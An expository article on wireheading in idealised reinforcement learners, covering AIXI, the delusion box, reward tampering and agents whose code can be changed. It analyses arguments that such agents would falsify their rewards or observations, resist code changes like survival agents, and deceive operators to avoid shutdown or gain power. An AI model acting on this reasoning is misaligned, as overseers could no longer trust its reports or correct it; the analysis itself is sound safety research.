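# Wireheading in universal reinforcement learners: the delusion box, AIXI approximations and value reinforcement learning

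## Universal agents and what it means to wirehead

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal, or of the evidence others use to judge it, instead of achieving what the signal represents. The term comes from experiments on rats, and researchers now apply it to computer programs as well. Wireheading matters most in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, because such a system has no goal apart from the reward. If it could set the reward itself, it would seem to have no reason to do the task.

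Between 2011 and 2019 a small group of researchers asked whether this is true of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. They worked mainly with AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, and with related agents that pursue something other than reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since no computer could finish its calculations. It is useful because it is exactly specified, so researchers can study what a perfect reward learner would do by analyzing a formula. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

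### Actions and percepts

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, the guide to a set of browser demonstrations of AIXI, defines a reward learner's percept as a pair consisting of an observation o, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

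*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a chess-playing agent as its example throughout. The agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) has the same scheme, with a reward of 0 at all other times. Suppose the agent observes the position on the board and receives its reward through a sensor that registers a judge's verdict. The reward expresses the judge's opinion of the game, but to the agent it is just another input, arriving by the same route as the board position. If the agent can also alter the sensor so that it reports 1 whatever the judge decides, it can receive a 1 either by winning at chess or by tampering with the sensor.

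In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter explained that he split the percept this way because people would eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they would want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. This works as long as the agent receives the reward that people sent.

### The AIXI formula

If an agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could simply pick the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does not know this, so it puts in place of the true environment a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter's one-line definition of the action at step k, for an agent that lives until step m, is:

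aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The symbol in round brackets after each max or Σ is the thing over which the maximum or sum runs. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program, a candidate for how the world works. The last sum includes only those programs that, when a universal computer runs them on the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.
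- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) halves with every extra bit. A program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff had worked out for prediction in the 1960s.
- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- The sums average over the percepts that might come, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to act again.

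AIXI learns by dropping each program from the sum once its output disagrees with the history. The remaining programs share the weight.

AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may well do better in a single environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. The action that leads to 1 in one environment leads to 0 in the other, so no agent can do well in both unless it knows beforehand which one it is in. The guarantee also concerns only the rewards that appear in the percepts, and the formula has no term for what the judge thinks.

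For example, suppose the chess player has 100 steps, enough for two games of 50 moves. Winning both gives a total reward of 2, since all other steps give 0. Suppose also that altering the sensor takes 10 steps and then yields 1 at each of the remaining 90, while a failed attempt loses both games, for a total of −2. If the agent assigns probability p to success, the expected reward from tampering is 90p − 2(1 − p), which exceeds 2 when p is greater than 4/92, or about 4 per cent. The agent may therefore tamper even if it is almost sure to win at chess and almost sure to fail with the sensor. Most of the difference comes from how often it receives the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point that an AI in control of its reward could receive the maximum at every time step, and not only when it has satisfied a human request.

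### The same agent with other utilities

Reward is only one thing that such an agent might maximise. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a general agent of which AIXI is a special case. It has a utility function u(h), which gives a number to any history h, and a horizon function w(t, k), which fixes how much the utility at a future step k counts for an agent that is deciding at step t. It also has a prior ρ, its initial beliefs about which program is the true environment. With e for a whole percept and |h| for the length of the history, two equations define the value of an action a and the value of a history:

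v(ha) = Σ(e) ρ(e | ha) · v(hae)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max(a) v(ha)

The value of an action is the probability-weighted average of the values of the histories it may lead to. The value of a history is its utility, scaled by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action that can follow it. The agent takes the action with the highest value. If ρ is the 2^(−ℓ(q)) prior and u returns the latest reward, the agent is AIXI.

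Ring and Orseau compare four agents that share this machinery:

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k), so an early success counts for more |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the input, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
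| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more environments | 1 exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

This set-up is useful because it isolates the goal. All four agents learn and plan in the same way, with unlimited computing power. If one tampers with its inputs and another doesn't, the difference must come from u or w, not from one agent being cleverer.

### An agent outside its environment

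The formulas assume a separation between agent and environment that no physical machine has. Hutter models the two as computers that exchange messages but have private work tapes, so the environment cannot read or damage the agent's program. AIXI's hypotheses are also all computable, while AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings and point to a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues that embeds the agent in its world and allows for other universal agents there. Ring and Orseau had already called the separation unrealistic. They relaxed it first with the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts, and then by letting the environment change the agent's code.

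AIXI can interfere with its reward sensor even though it sits outside the environment. The private tape protects its calculations, but its percepts come from the environment's program, and a sensor bolted to a chess table is part of the environment. AIXI weighs some programs in which the reward depends only on the board and others in which a certain arm movement fixes every later reward at 1. If the arm once knocks the sensor and an unearned 1 arrives, AIXI rules out every program in which only the board matters, because those programs contradict the history. It can then predict how its arm will affect its rewards without any concept of itself or of cheating.

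AIXI may never discover that tampering works. Aslanides notes that it learns to predict correctly how well its own policy will do, but it does not always find the best policy, because it explores too little in some environments. Any claim that AIXI would tamper is therefore true only if the agent already gives enough probability to the idea that tampering works.

### Tampering and misspecified rewards

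James Olds and Peter Milner published the original wireheading experiments in 1954. According to *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014), they implanted an electrode in a part of a rat's brain responsible for reward and gave the rat a lever that delivered a small shock through it. The rat pressed the lever constantly and would cross an electrified grid to reach it. It lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Eating normally gives a rat pleasure and also keeps it alive, but the electrode supplied only the pleasure.

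The chess player that alters its sensor is doing what the rat did. A more ordinary failure looks similar but is distinct. Designers may reward the wrong thing, and the agent may exploit their mistake without touching the signal. Ring and Orseau mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore. It soon finds that turning in circles is the optimal behaviour. The robot's sensors are accurate and its reward arrives as designed, but the rule is faulty. The chess equivalent would be a rule that rewards every captured piece. An agent under that rule might hunt pawns and neglect checkmate, yet each reward would still correspond to a real capture.

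The remedies also differ. A rule that rewards only victory would stop the pawn-hunting but would not fix the sensor, because a sensor stuck at 1 reports 1 under any rule. Researchers do not always use the term "wireheading" so strictly. Ring and Orseau discuss the circling robot and the reprogramming of reward hardware together, as shortcuts that designers did not want, and Yampolskiy extends the word to drugs, counterfeit money and cheating in exams. Everitt and Hutter reserve it for an agent that modifies its sensors so that they always report the maximum, which is the narrower sense needed for the chess example.

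### Warnings before 2011

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, had done something similar decades earlier. It searched for discoveries in many fields and could change its own heuristics and goals. Yampolskiy quotes Stephen Omohundro's 2008 account of a rule that arose inside it. The rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it earned a very high rating while contributing nothing. In another episode, which Lenat himself described, Eurisko changed its standards overnight so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. The first episode is the clearer case of wireheading, because the rule falsified the record on which its rating depended, while the second is closer to a change of goal. Lenat solved the problem by moving the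 code for the reward function out of Eurisko's reach. AIXI has a similar protection by construction, but it covers only the agent's own program and leaves the sensor exposed.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, in which Hutter first set out AIXI in March 2000, ended with a discussion of consciousness, non-computable physics and computational requirements, but did not mention agents that control their reward. By January 2003, Hutter was warning that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them, a problem he expected with any intelligence superior to humans, not just AIXI. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same warning in Hutter's 2005 book. Where there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward directly, but Hutter thought that it would "probably resist"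 for the same reason most humans avoid hard drugs, which is the long-term consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, was less reassured. Before Ring and Orseau's paper, he argued informally that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and that its users could then no longer use that channel to train it.

Hutter's comparison with drugs is weak because an agent can tamper with its reward and still look after itself. Take a robot whose reward follows its battery level. If it locks the reading at full and then neglects to charge, it stops working and collects no more reward, so a far-sighted robot would have reason to leave the reading alone. But AIXI receives observations as well as rewards, so it could monitor the battery by other means after locking the reading. A robot that tampers and also keeps itself charged collects more reward than one that only charges.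 In 2012 Hutter still answered "Likely no" to the question of whether AIXI would take drugs, though he now referred readers to Ring and Orseau. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) take nearly the opposite view in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They hold that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward, and they review the arguments that AIXI would act on this incentive.

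The later argument also treats survival differently. In 2003, Hutter gave survival as the reason for an agent not to tamper with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents, as speculation, a scenario in which the AI first secures its electricity and spare parts, then tampers with its reward once nobody can stop it.

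## The delusion box and the agents that use it

The delusion box is an imaginary device that lets an agent change any of its inputs in any way it chooses. Ring and Orseau introduced it to reason about all such tampering at once, rather than about single cases such as a chess player that alters its reward sensor. They argued that reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would all use the box, but that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because it would learn more from the real world than from a program it had written itself.

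### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the world outside the agent into two parts. The inner environment holds everything the designers care about, such as the chessboard, the opponent and the judge. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation oₑ, and the box turns it into the observation o that the agent receives:

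o = d(a, oₑ)

Here d is a program that the box runs. The action a appears in the formula because the agent supplies this program as part of its action, which therefore has two components:

a = ⟨d, aₑ⟩

The ordinary action aₑ goes to the inner environment, where it might move a bishop. The program d goes to the box, which applies it to that step's observation. At the start, the box runs the identity function, so o = oₑ and the agent sees the world as it is. After that, the agent can send a new program whenever it acts.

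For the chess player, oₑ is an image of the board together with the judge's reward. One possible program leaves the image unchanged and replaces the reward with 1. Another replaces the image with a picture of the opponent in checkmate.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that the inner environment cannot read the program that the agent sends to the box. The environment receives the agent's other actions but has no access to the tampering, so it cannot penalise the tampering as such. Ring and Orseau made this assumption partly for simplicity and partly to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

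Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored, and that P(DB), the probability it assigns to there being a delusion box, has become as high as each argument needs. A learning agent does not know in advance that its actions have two components. It treats the inner environment and the box together as one unknown world, and has to find out by trial that some of what it does changes the inner environment and some changes only what it sees.

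Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original rat experiment when the agent is a reward learner. Other agents have no reward signal, so for them the box extends the idea of wireheading.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that the function receives, and puts the delusion box in the second category. A simpler example in the paper is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Ring and Orseau's reward learner can tamper with its reward more easily than the car can, because the reward is part of the observation and the box can overwrite it directly. The car more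 closely resembles their goal-seeking agent, which judges its success from what it observes.

### The reinforcement-learning agent

Statement 1 in Ring and Orseau is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the obvious program for the box is one that always reports 1. The argument compares the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone. Both values can be written as averages per step, because the number of steps in the planning horizon multiplies both and cancels.

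Suppose the agent uses the box. If the box exists, the agent receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, the worst that can happen is a reward of 0 throughout. The value is therefore at least P(DB):

v(yes) ≥ P(DB) · 1 + (1 − P(DB)) · 0 = P(DB)

Now suppose it does not. If the box exists, the agent receives whatever it can earn honestly, an average of r per step. If there is no box, the best that can happen is a reward of 1 throughout:

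v(no) ≤ P(DB) · r + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r)

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the lowest possible value of using it exceeds the highest possible value of not using it. That happens when P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r). Moving both terms in P(DB) to the left gives P(DB) · (2 − r) > 1, and so:

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

| Average reward without the box (r) | The agent uses the box no later than when P(DB) exceeds |
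|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that already earns a high reward needs to be more confident in the box, because it has less to gain and just as much to lose. At r = 1, the box cannot increase the agent's reward, and the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed. A chess player that wins every game in 50 moves, with a reward of 1 for the win and 0 at all other steps, averages only 0.02 per step. Its threshold is about 0.505, so even winning every game does little to keep it from using the box.

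The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that, in a world without a box, an agent that never tried to tamper would get a reward of 1 at every step and one that did would get nothing, which is true of few worlds. Suppose instead that sending a program to a nonexistent box has no effect, and that the agent gets r from its ordinary actions either way. Using the box is then worth P(DB) + (1 − P(DB)) · r, and not using it is worth r. The difference is P(DB) · (1 − r), which is positive for any probability above zero if r < 1. This is why a chess player with 100 steps left can do better by tampering when the probability of a box is about 4 per cent, far below the 50 per cent or more in the table.

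Ring and Orseau also define a version of each agent that fully knows its environment and so does not need to learn. The argument about the reward learner is simplest for this version. P(DB) is 1, using the box is worth 1 per step, and leaving it alone is worth r, so the agent uses the box whenever r is below 1. Statement 1 is harder to argue only because the agent is uncertain about its environment.

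Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the argument works for any initial beliefs about the world, not only AIXI's. It also holds if the agent plans with the single most probable program instead of a weighted mixture. Ring and Orseau add that the box would also be used by a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. The proof requirement doesn't rule out using the box, because doing so is not a mistake by the agent's own standard.

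Statement 1 does not establish that the agent stops playing chess. The box program and the ordinary action are separate components, so the agent can tamper and move a bishop in the same step. But it no longer has any reason to move the bishop well. With the reward fixed at 1, every move is equally good unless it affects the agent's ability to keep using the box, and Ring and Orseau break ties by an arbitrary ordering of the actions. They conclude that the agent "probably fails to perform the desired task", and their argument supports little more than that.

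### The goal-seeking agent

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. This agent succeeds when its observations pass a test. It can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success.

Let |o⁺| be the length of the shortest series of observations that would pass the test, and let l be the number of actions the agent would need to pass it without the box. Each action brings one observation, so l cannot be smaller than |o⁺|. If the agent programs the box to produce the shortest series, it succeeds after |o⁺| steps, provided that the box exists. Otherwise it succeeds after l steps at the earliest:

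v(yes) ≥ P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|)

v(no) ≤ 2^(−l)

The box is certain to be better when P(DB) · 2^(−|o⁺|) > 2^(−l). Multiplying both sides by 2^(|o⁺|) gives:

P(DB) > 2^(|o⁺| − l)

Suppose the chess player's goal is to observe a win, three observations in a row count as a win, and an honest win takes ten moves. Then |o⁺| = 3 and l = 10. A faked win is worth 1/8 if the box works, and a real one is worth 1/1,024. The threshold is therefore 2^(−7), or 1/128, which is about 0.8 per cent. An agent that was 99 per cent sure there was no box would still try to use it, because the remaining 1 per cent is above the threshold.

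The threshold for P(DB) doubles with each step fewer that faking the win saves. If faking it saves only one step, P(DB) must exceed 0.5. If it saves none, the threshold is 1 and the box offers no advantage.

The figure of 0.008 depends heavily on how steeply the agent discounts delayed rewards. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1 per cent instead of half, the same seven-step saving would give a threshold of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. An agent that did not discount delayed rewards would have no reason to prefer a doubtful box to a certain win. It might still prefer the box to an uncertain win. With a 60 per cent chance of beating its opponent, for example, it would do better by using the box once P(DB) is above 0.6. Ring and Orseau's formula leaves out the possibility of losing, and including it would only strengthen their conclusion.

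### The prediction-seeking agent

The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. Hibbard's brief explanation is that the agent uses the box because a program can generate observations that are easier to predict than those of the real environment. Ring and Orseau argue for Statement 3 less directly, by counting the errors a good predictor makes before it has learned its environment.

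*Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) explains the counting with a simple case. Suppose N hypotheses each predict a definite sequence of zeros and ones, and one of them is true. The predictor takes a majority vote among the hypotheses that still fit the data. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and the predictor discards them. The true hypothesis always survives, so with 1,024 hypotheses the predictor can make at most 10 errors.

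The same reasoning works when hypotheses have different weights. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and each error removes at least half of what is left. If the true environment has weight w, the total never falls below w, so the number of errors is at most log₂(1/w). A 1,000-bit program has a weight of 2^(−1,000) under AIXI's prior, so the bound is about 1,000 errors.

The halving also holds when there are more than two possible inputs. The predictor chooses the input with the most weight behind it, so when it is wrong, the input that arrives has no more weight than the chosen one, and therefore at most half of the total. Only hypotheses that predicted that input remain. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, which Ring and Orseau cite for their error count, proves a related bound for a deterministic environment. The amounts by which the predictor falls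 short of certainty about each input that arrives add up, over all time, to at most ln(1/w).

Ring and Orseau apply this to two things the agent might learn, that its environment has a delusion box and exactly which environment it is in. The set of all environments with a box has more weight than any single member, so the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that it has a box than to identify its exact environment. If the whole set has a weight of 1/16 and the true environment has a weight of 2^(−1,000), the error counts are about 4 for the box and about 1,000 for the exact environment.

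Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless run of zeros. It doesn't have to know what the inner environment is like, because every environment with a working box would give it the same zeros. It therefore avoids the errors it might otherwise make while learning about the inner environment.

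The gain is smaller than it looks, though. In a deterministic environment, an agent that never used the box would also make only about 1,000 errors in its whole life, so the box can prevent at most that many. If the agent made all its errors before it discovered the box, it would gain nothing by using it. The reward learner, by contrast, gets an extra 1 − r from the box at every step for as long as it lives. Statement 3 is stronger when the inner environment contains real randomness. If an input depends on the toss of a fair coin, even a perfect predictor is wrong half the time, so an agent that blocks out the coin is better off forever. It may not even need a box, because it could do nearly as well by facing a blank wall.

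### Drugs and blindness

All three agents tamper with their inputs, but with very different effects on what they know. The reward learner's program can replace the reward without changing the rest of the observation, so the chess player that has fixed its reward at 1 still sees the actual board.

The other two agents' utility depends on the observations themselves, so they have no separate reward to overwrite. The goal-seeking agent generally has to replace real observations with false ones to pass its test. It needs to do so only until it passes, because it can succeed only once and later input adds no utility. The prediction-seeking agent has to keep replacing real observations, because any real one could cause a prediction error.

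Ring and Orseau compare the agents' use of the delusion box with drug use. Like a drug user, the reward learner gets its reward without the activity the reward was meant to encourage, but it can still reason and still receives information from the world, which they say a human user does not. They consider the two blinded agents closer to human users because these agents have cut themselves off from their surroundings.

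Another reason to doubt Hutter's suggestion that AIXI would resist tampering as most people resist hard drugs is that the delusion box changes an agent's inputs but not its utility function. Hibbard says he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would change his motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others, which he cares about now. A reward learner that considers using the box foresees having the same goal as today and fulfilling it completely, so it has nothing to avoid.

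Everitt and Hutter make a different comparison, to the experience machine that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give a person the most pleasant delusions possible but make that person useless to the real world. They say that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter it, while an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world would not. A reward learner with a delusion box can give up less than a person in Nozick's machine, since it needs to falsify only its reward and can keep an accurate view of everything else. That accurate view is useful when something in the environment can harm the agent, which cannot happen in Statements 1 to 3, where all the agents are immortal.

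### What the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they are written formally. Some gaps are easy to fill. For instance, Ring and Orseau claim that the value of using the box is strictly greater than P(DB), but an agent that expected nothing from a world without a box would value using the box at exactly P(DB). Hibbard changes "strictly greater than" to "at least", and the conclusion still follows.

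A more serious gap is that P(DB) treats the existence of a box as a yes-or-no matter. The calculation for the reward learner requires a box that works from now until the end of the planning horizon. A sensor that jams after ten steps would ordinarily count as a box, but an agent planning a thousand steps ahead could not expect an average reward of 1 from it. P(DB) therefore has to mean the probability of a reliable box, which may be much lower than the probability that some kind of tampering is possible.

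Ring and Orseau also rely on the expectation that each learning agent will come to behave like the version that knows its environment. There was already reason to doubt this for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) credits Orseau's work from 2010 and 2013 with showing that AIXI does not achieve this kind of long-run optimality in all computable environments. Ring and Orseau's arguments are therefore most secure for an agent that already knows about the box.

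### A box that is costly to use

In Ring and Orseau's construction, the agent sends the box a program along with its ordinary action, so it can use the box without using up a turn. The program takes effect at once and cannot fail. Real tampering takes time and may fail. In the chess example, altering the sensor took ten steps.

A cost of this kind is easy to add to Statement 1. Let c be the fraction of the planning horizon that the agent must spend on setting up the box, and assume that it earns nothing during that time. The value of using the box is then at least P(DB) · (1 − c), and the condition becomes:

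P(DB) > 1/(2 − r − c)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step and needs a tenth of its horizon to set up the box has a threshold of 0.71 instead of 0.67. If it earns 0.9 per step, the threshold rises from 0.91 to 1, and the argument no longer gives it any reason to tamper, because losing 0.9 per step for a tenth of the horizon cancels out gaining 0.1 per step for the rest. If the set-up takes 10 steps, c is 0.1 for an agent that looks 100 steps ahead but 0.01 for one that looks 1,000 steps ahead, so at 0.9 per step the longer horizon lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.92. The same formula applies if c is the probability that the attempt destroys the sensor and leaves the reward at 0 for good.

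The goal-seeking agent is more sensitive to delay. Each step of set-up adds one to the length of the shortcut and doubles the threshold. In the example with |o⁺| = 3 and l = 10, seven steps of set-up remove the advantage.

Many consequences that would matter to the designers do not affect a reward learner's utility. If the chess player loses every game while its box reports 1, its utility is unchanged, because the losses never reach it as lower rewards. A consequence deters a reward learner only if it delays the false reward, interrupts it or makes it less likely. This limits how far designers can deter tampering by attaching bad consequences to it in the inner environment.

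People who notice the tampering might interrupt it. The box program is hidden from the inner environment, but a judge could notice the agent's poor play and repair the sensor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that tampering could have bad consequences for an agent if its operators notice, but does not conclude that the agent would therefore behave well. If the agent expects a much larger reward from tampering later, it has a reason to deceive its operators and prevent them from shutting it down in the meantime. The risk of discovery can therefore delay tampering without making the agent more interested in its task.

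### A box that the agent never finds

Statement 1 applies after the exploration is over. Hibbard restates the reasoning that an agent can raise P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1 as it explores, so it eventually passes the threshold for any r below 1. An agent that does not explore in the right place will never reach that threshold, however intelligent it is.

AIXI explores only when it expects that what it might learn will bring it more reward. Genewein and colleagues note that it has no bonus for novelty and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a simplified example with far fewer possible worlds than AIXI considers. The agent must explore early in its life, but from the hundredth step onwards, exploring further is so unlikely to increase its reward that it is not worth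 the reward it would give up. If such an agent has not found the delusion box by then, it may never find it.

In an extreme case, Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy and build a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. An agent that never deviates never sees evidence against this belief, so the belief stays as strong as it was at the start. They call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of this zero-reward "hell" keeps the agent on the policy. AIXI departs from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from continuing to follow it.

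Suppose the policy is to play good chess and always send the identity program to the box. Leike and Hutter's theorem lets the designer choose how low the agent's expected average reward must fall before it might deviate from this policy. If the designer chooses 0.01, the prior makes any deviation worth at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, even if tampering would in fact give a reward of 1 at every step. A chess player that expects an average reward of 0.02 from honest play will therefore never try tampering. This does not contradict Statement 1, since such an agent assigns very little probability to a box that it could use safely. It does show that the assumption of prior exploration excludes some agents that otherwise fit the definition of AIXI.

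A dogmatic prior is an artificial construction, and nobody has proposed it as a practical defence against wireheading. The more realistic worry is that correcting AIXI's lack of exploration would make it more likely to discover that it can control its own reward. Leike and Hutter mention that an extra exploration component or optimism about unknown options can reduce this lack, and either change would also make the agent more capable. Exploration has other dangers too, since *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* argues that an agent that explores enough to be optimal in the long run will also fall into any traps that exist. But an agent that fails to find the box only because it is too cautious offers limited reassurance, as it could still come across the box by accident.

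### A goal in the world

All three arguments depend on the agents defining success by what they observe. The box controls observations completely, so each agent can use it to meet its own definition of success. Ring and Orseau say that such agents are interested only in "some inner value" and not in the environment itself.

The general agent from which they derive these three is less restricted, because its utility function applies to the whole history, including the agent's actions. In principle, a designer could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the agent sent the box anything but the identity program, and the agent would then leave the box alone. But the designer would have to know which actions to forbid. A real robot has no separate channel for a delusion box, only limbs that can do many things, and Everitt and Hutter consider it very hard to predict which sequences of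 movements will corrupt the sensors.

A designer might instead define the goal as a fact about the world, such as a winning position on the actual board. A false picture of checkmate does not win the game, so the box's ability to produce the right observations does not imply that it can produce the highest utility. Statements 1 to 3 therefore do not apply to such an agent. For this reason, Hibbard presents his examples of agents that do not delude themselves as consistent with Ring and Orseau's results.

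## Self-deluding agents whose code can be changed

The agents in Statements 1 to 3 are immortal, so they risk nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper by placing the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They argue that a reward learner with a delusion box will then behave like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact.

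### A program inside the environment

In this version, the agent's code is text stored in the inner environment. An oracle, an imaginary device outside the environment, runs the code infinitely fast. The environment can therefore change the program but cannot slow it down. An action now has three parts:

a = ⟨d, aₑ, c′⟩

As before, d is the program for the delusion box and aₑ is the ordinary action. The new part, c′, is the code the agent proposes for its next version. The environment may install c′ or other code, and the agent's next observation includes c, the code actually installed. For example, a chess-playing agent might propose a faster copy of itself, and the judge might install a different program.

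The value of an action changes too. With h′ for the history after the next observation, it becomes:

v(h, a) = Σ(o) ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

The earlier formula assumed that the agent would always take the best available action next. This one uses c(h′), the action that the newly installed code would choose. A chess-playing agent that foresees being replaced by a bad program therefore predicts that program's bad moves and judges them by its current utility function u.

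An agent is called mortal if a change to its code could stop it from maximising its utility. Death can be temporary, because the environment may restore the code later.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent to compare with the other agents. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original, c₀, and 0 otherwise. It looks m steps ahead, like the reward learner. Knowledge of the world helps it only to avoid threats to its code, and gaining that knowledge may be dangerous.

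In Statement 5, Ring and Orseau claim that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. They describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 leaves the agent's code alone, while action 0 deletes it for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses action 0 again.

Let p be the probability that action 0 deletes the agent's code for a step, in which case the agent loses 1 unit of utility. Otherwise, suppose the action is harmless and may reveal a danger. Because the agent looks only m steps ahead, this knowledge can save it at most m units. Trying action 0 is not worthwhile if the expected loss, p, exceeds the largest possible expected gain, (1 − p) · m, which happens when p > m/(m + 1). For an agent that looks 100 steps ahead, this threshold is about 0.99. Above the threshold, the agent does not try action 0, so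 it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even necessary for survival.

Ring and Orseau expect the survival agent to avoid the delusion box in most environments, since false observations contain no information about threats. The exception is an environment that changes the code of agents that do not use the box.

### When a reward learner acts like a survival agent

Statement 6 is that the optimal reward learner with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it under special conditions:

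- The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton". The simpleton takes the same action at every step, makes the box output 0, and proposes itself as the next code.
- The agent can set its reward to 1 through the box and still receive everything that the inner environment outputs, including the true reward.
- The agent is the version that already knows its environment and does not need to learn.

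Under these conditions, the original program sets the box to output a reward of 1, because anything less would not be optimal, while the simpleton gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also the survival agent's utility. The reinforcement learner and the survival agent look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. For a chess-playing agent in this position, checkmate doesn't matter, but a judge who is about to replace its program matters a great deal. The agent can still see the judge coming because it has falsified only its reward.

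More generally, Ring and Orseau say that optimal reward learners in the real world can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that learning agents should do the same in the limit. They neither prove these claims nor specify the circumstances. In their conclusion, they describe goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents as mere survival agents too.

The condition that only two programs are possible matters. Suppose an engineer installs a faster program that makes exactly the same decisions. The survival agent's utility drops to 0 because its code is no longer c₀, but the reward learner still gets 1 at every step. If the simpleton instead left the box stuck at 1, the reward learner would get the same reward with or without its original code, so it would have no reason to defend that code. A reward learner protects its false reward, and protects its code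 only as far as the reward depends on it. This does not make it easier to correct, since it would also resist an engineer who tried to repair the sensor without changing its code.

### Staying safe while blind

The reward learner can delude itself and keep watch at the same time, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to blind themselves.

Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeking agent. It may first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box long enough to fake success. It may instead pursue the goal honestly, unless that is too dangerous.

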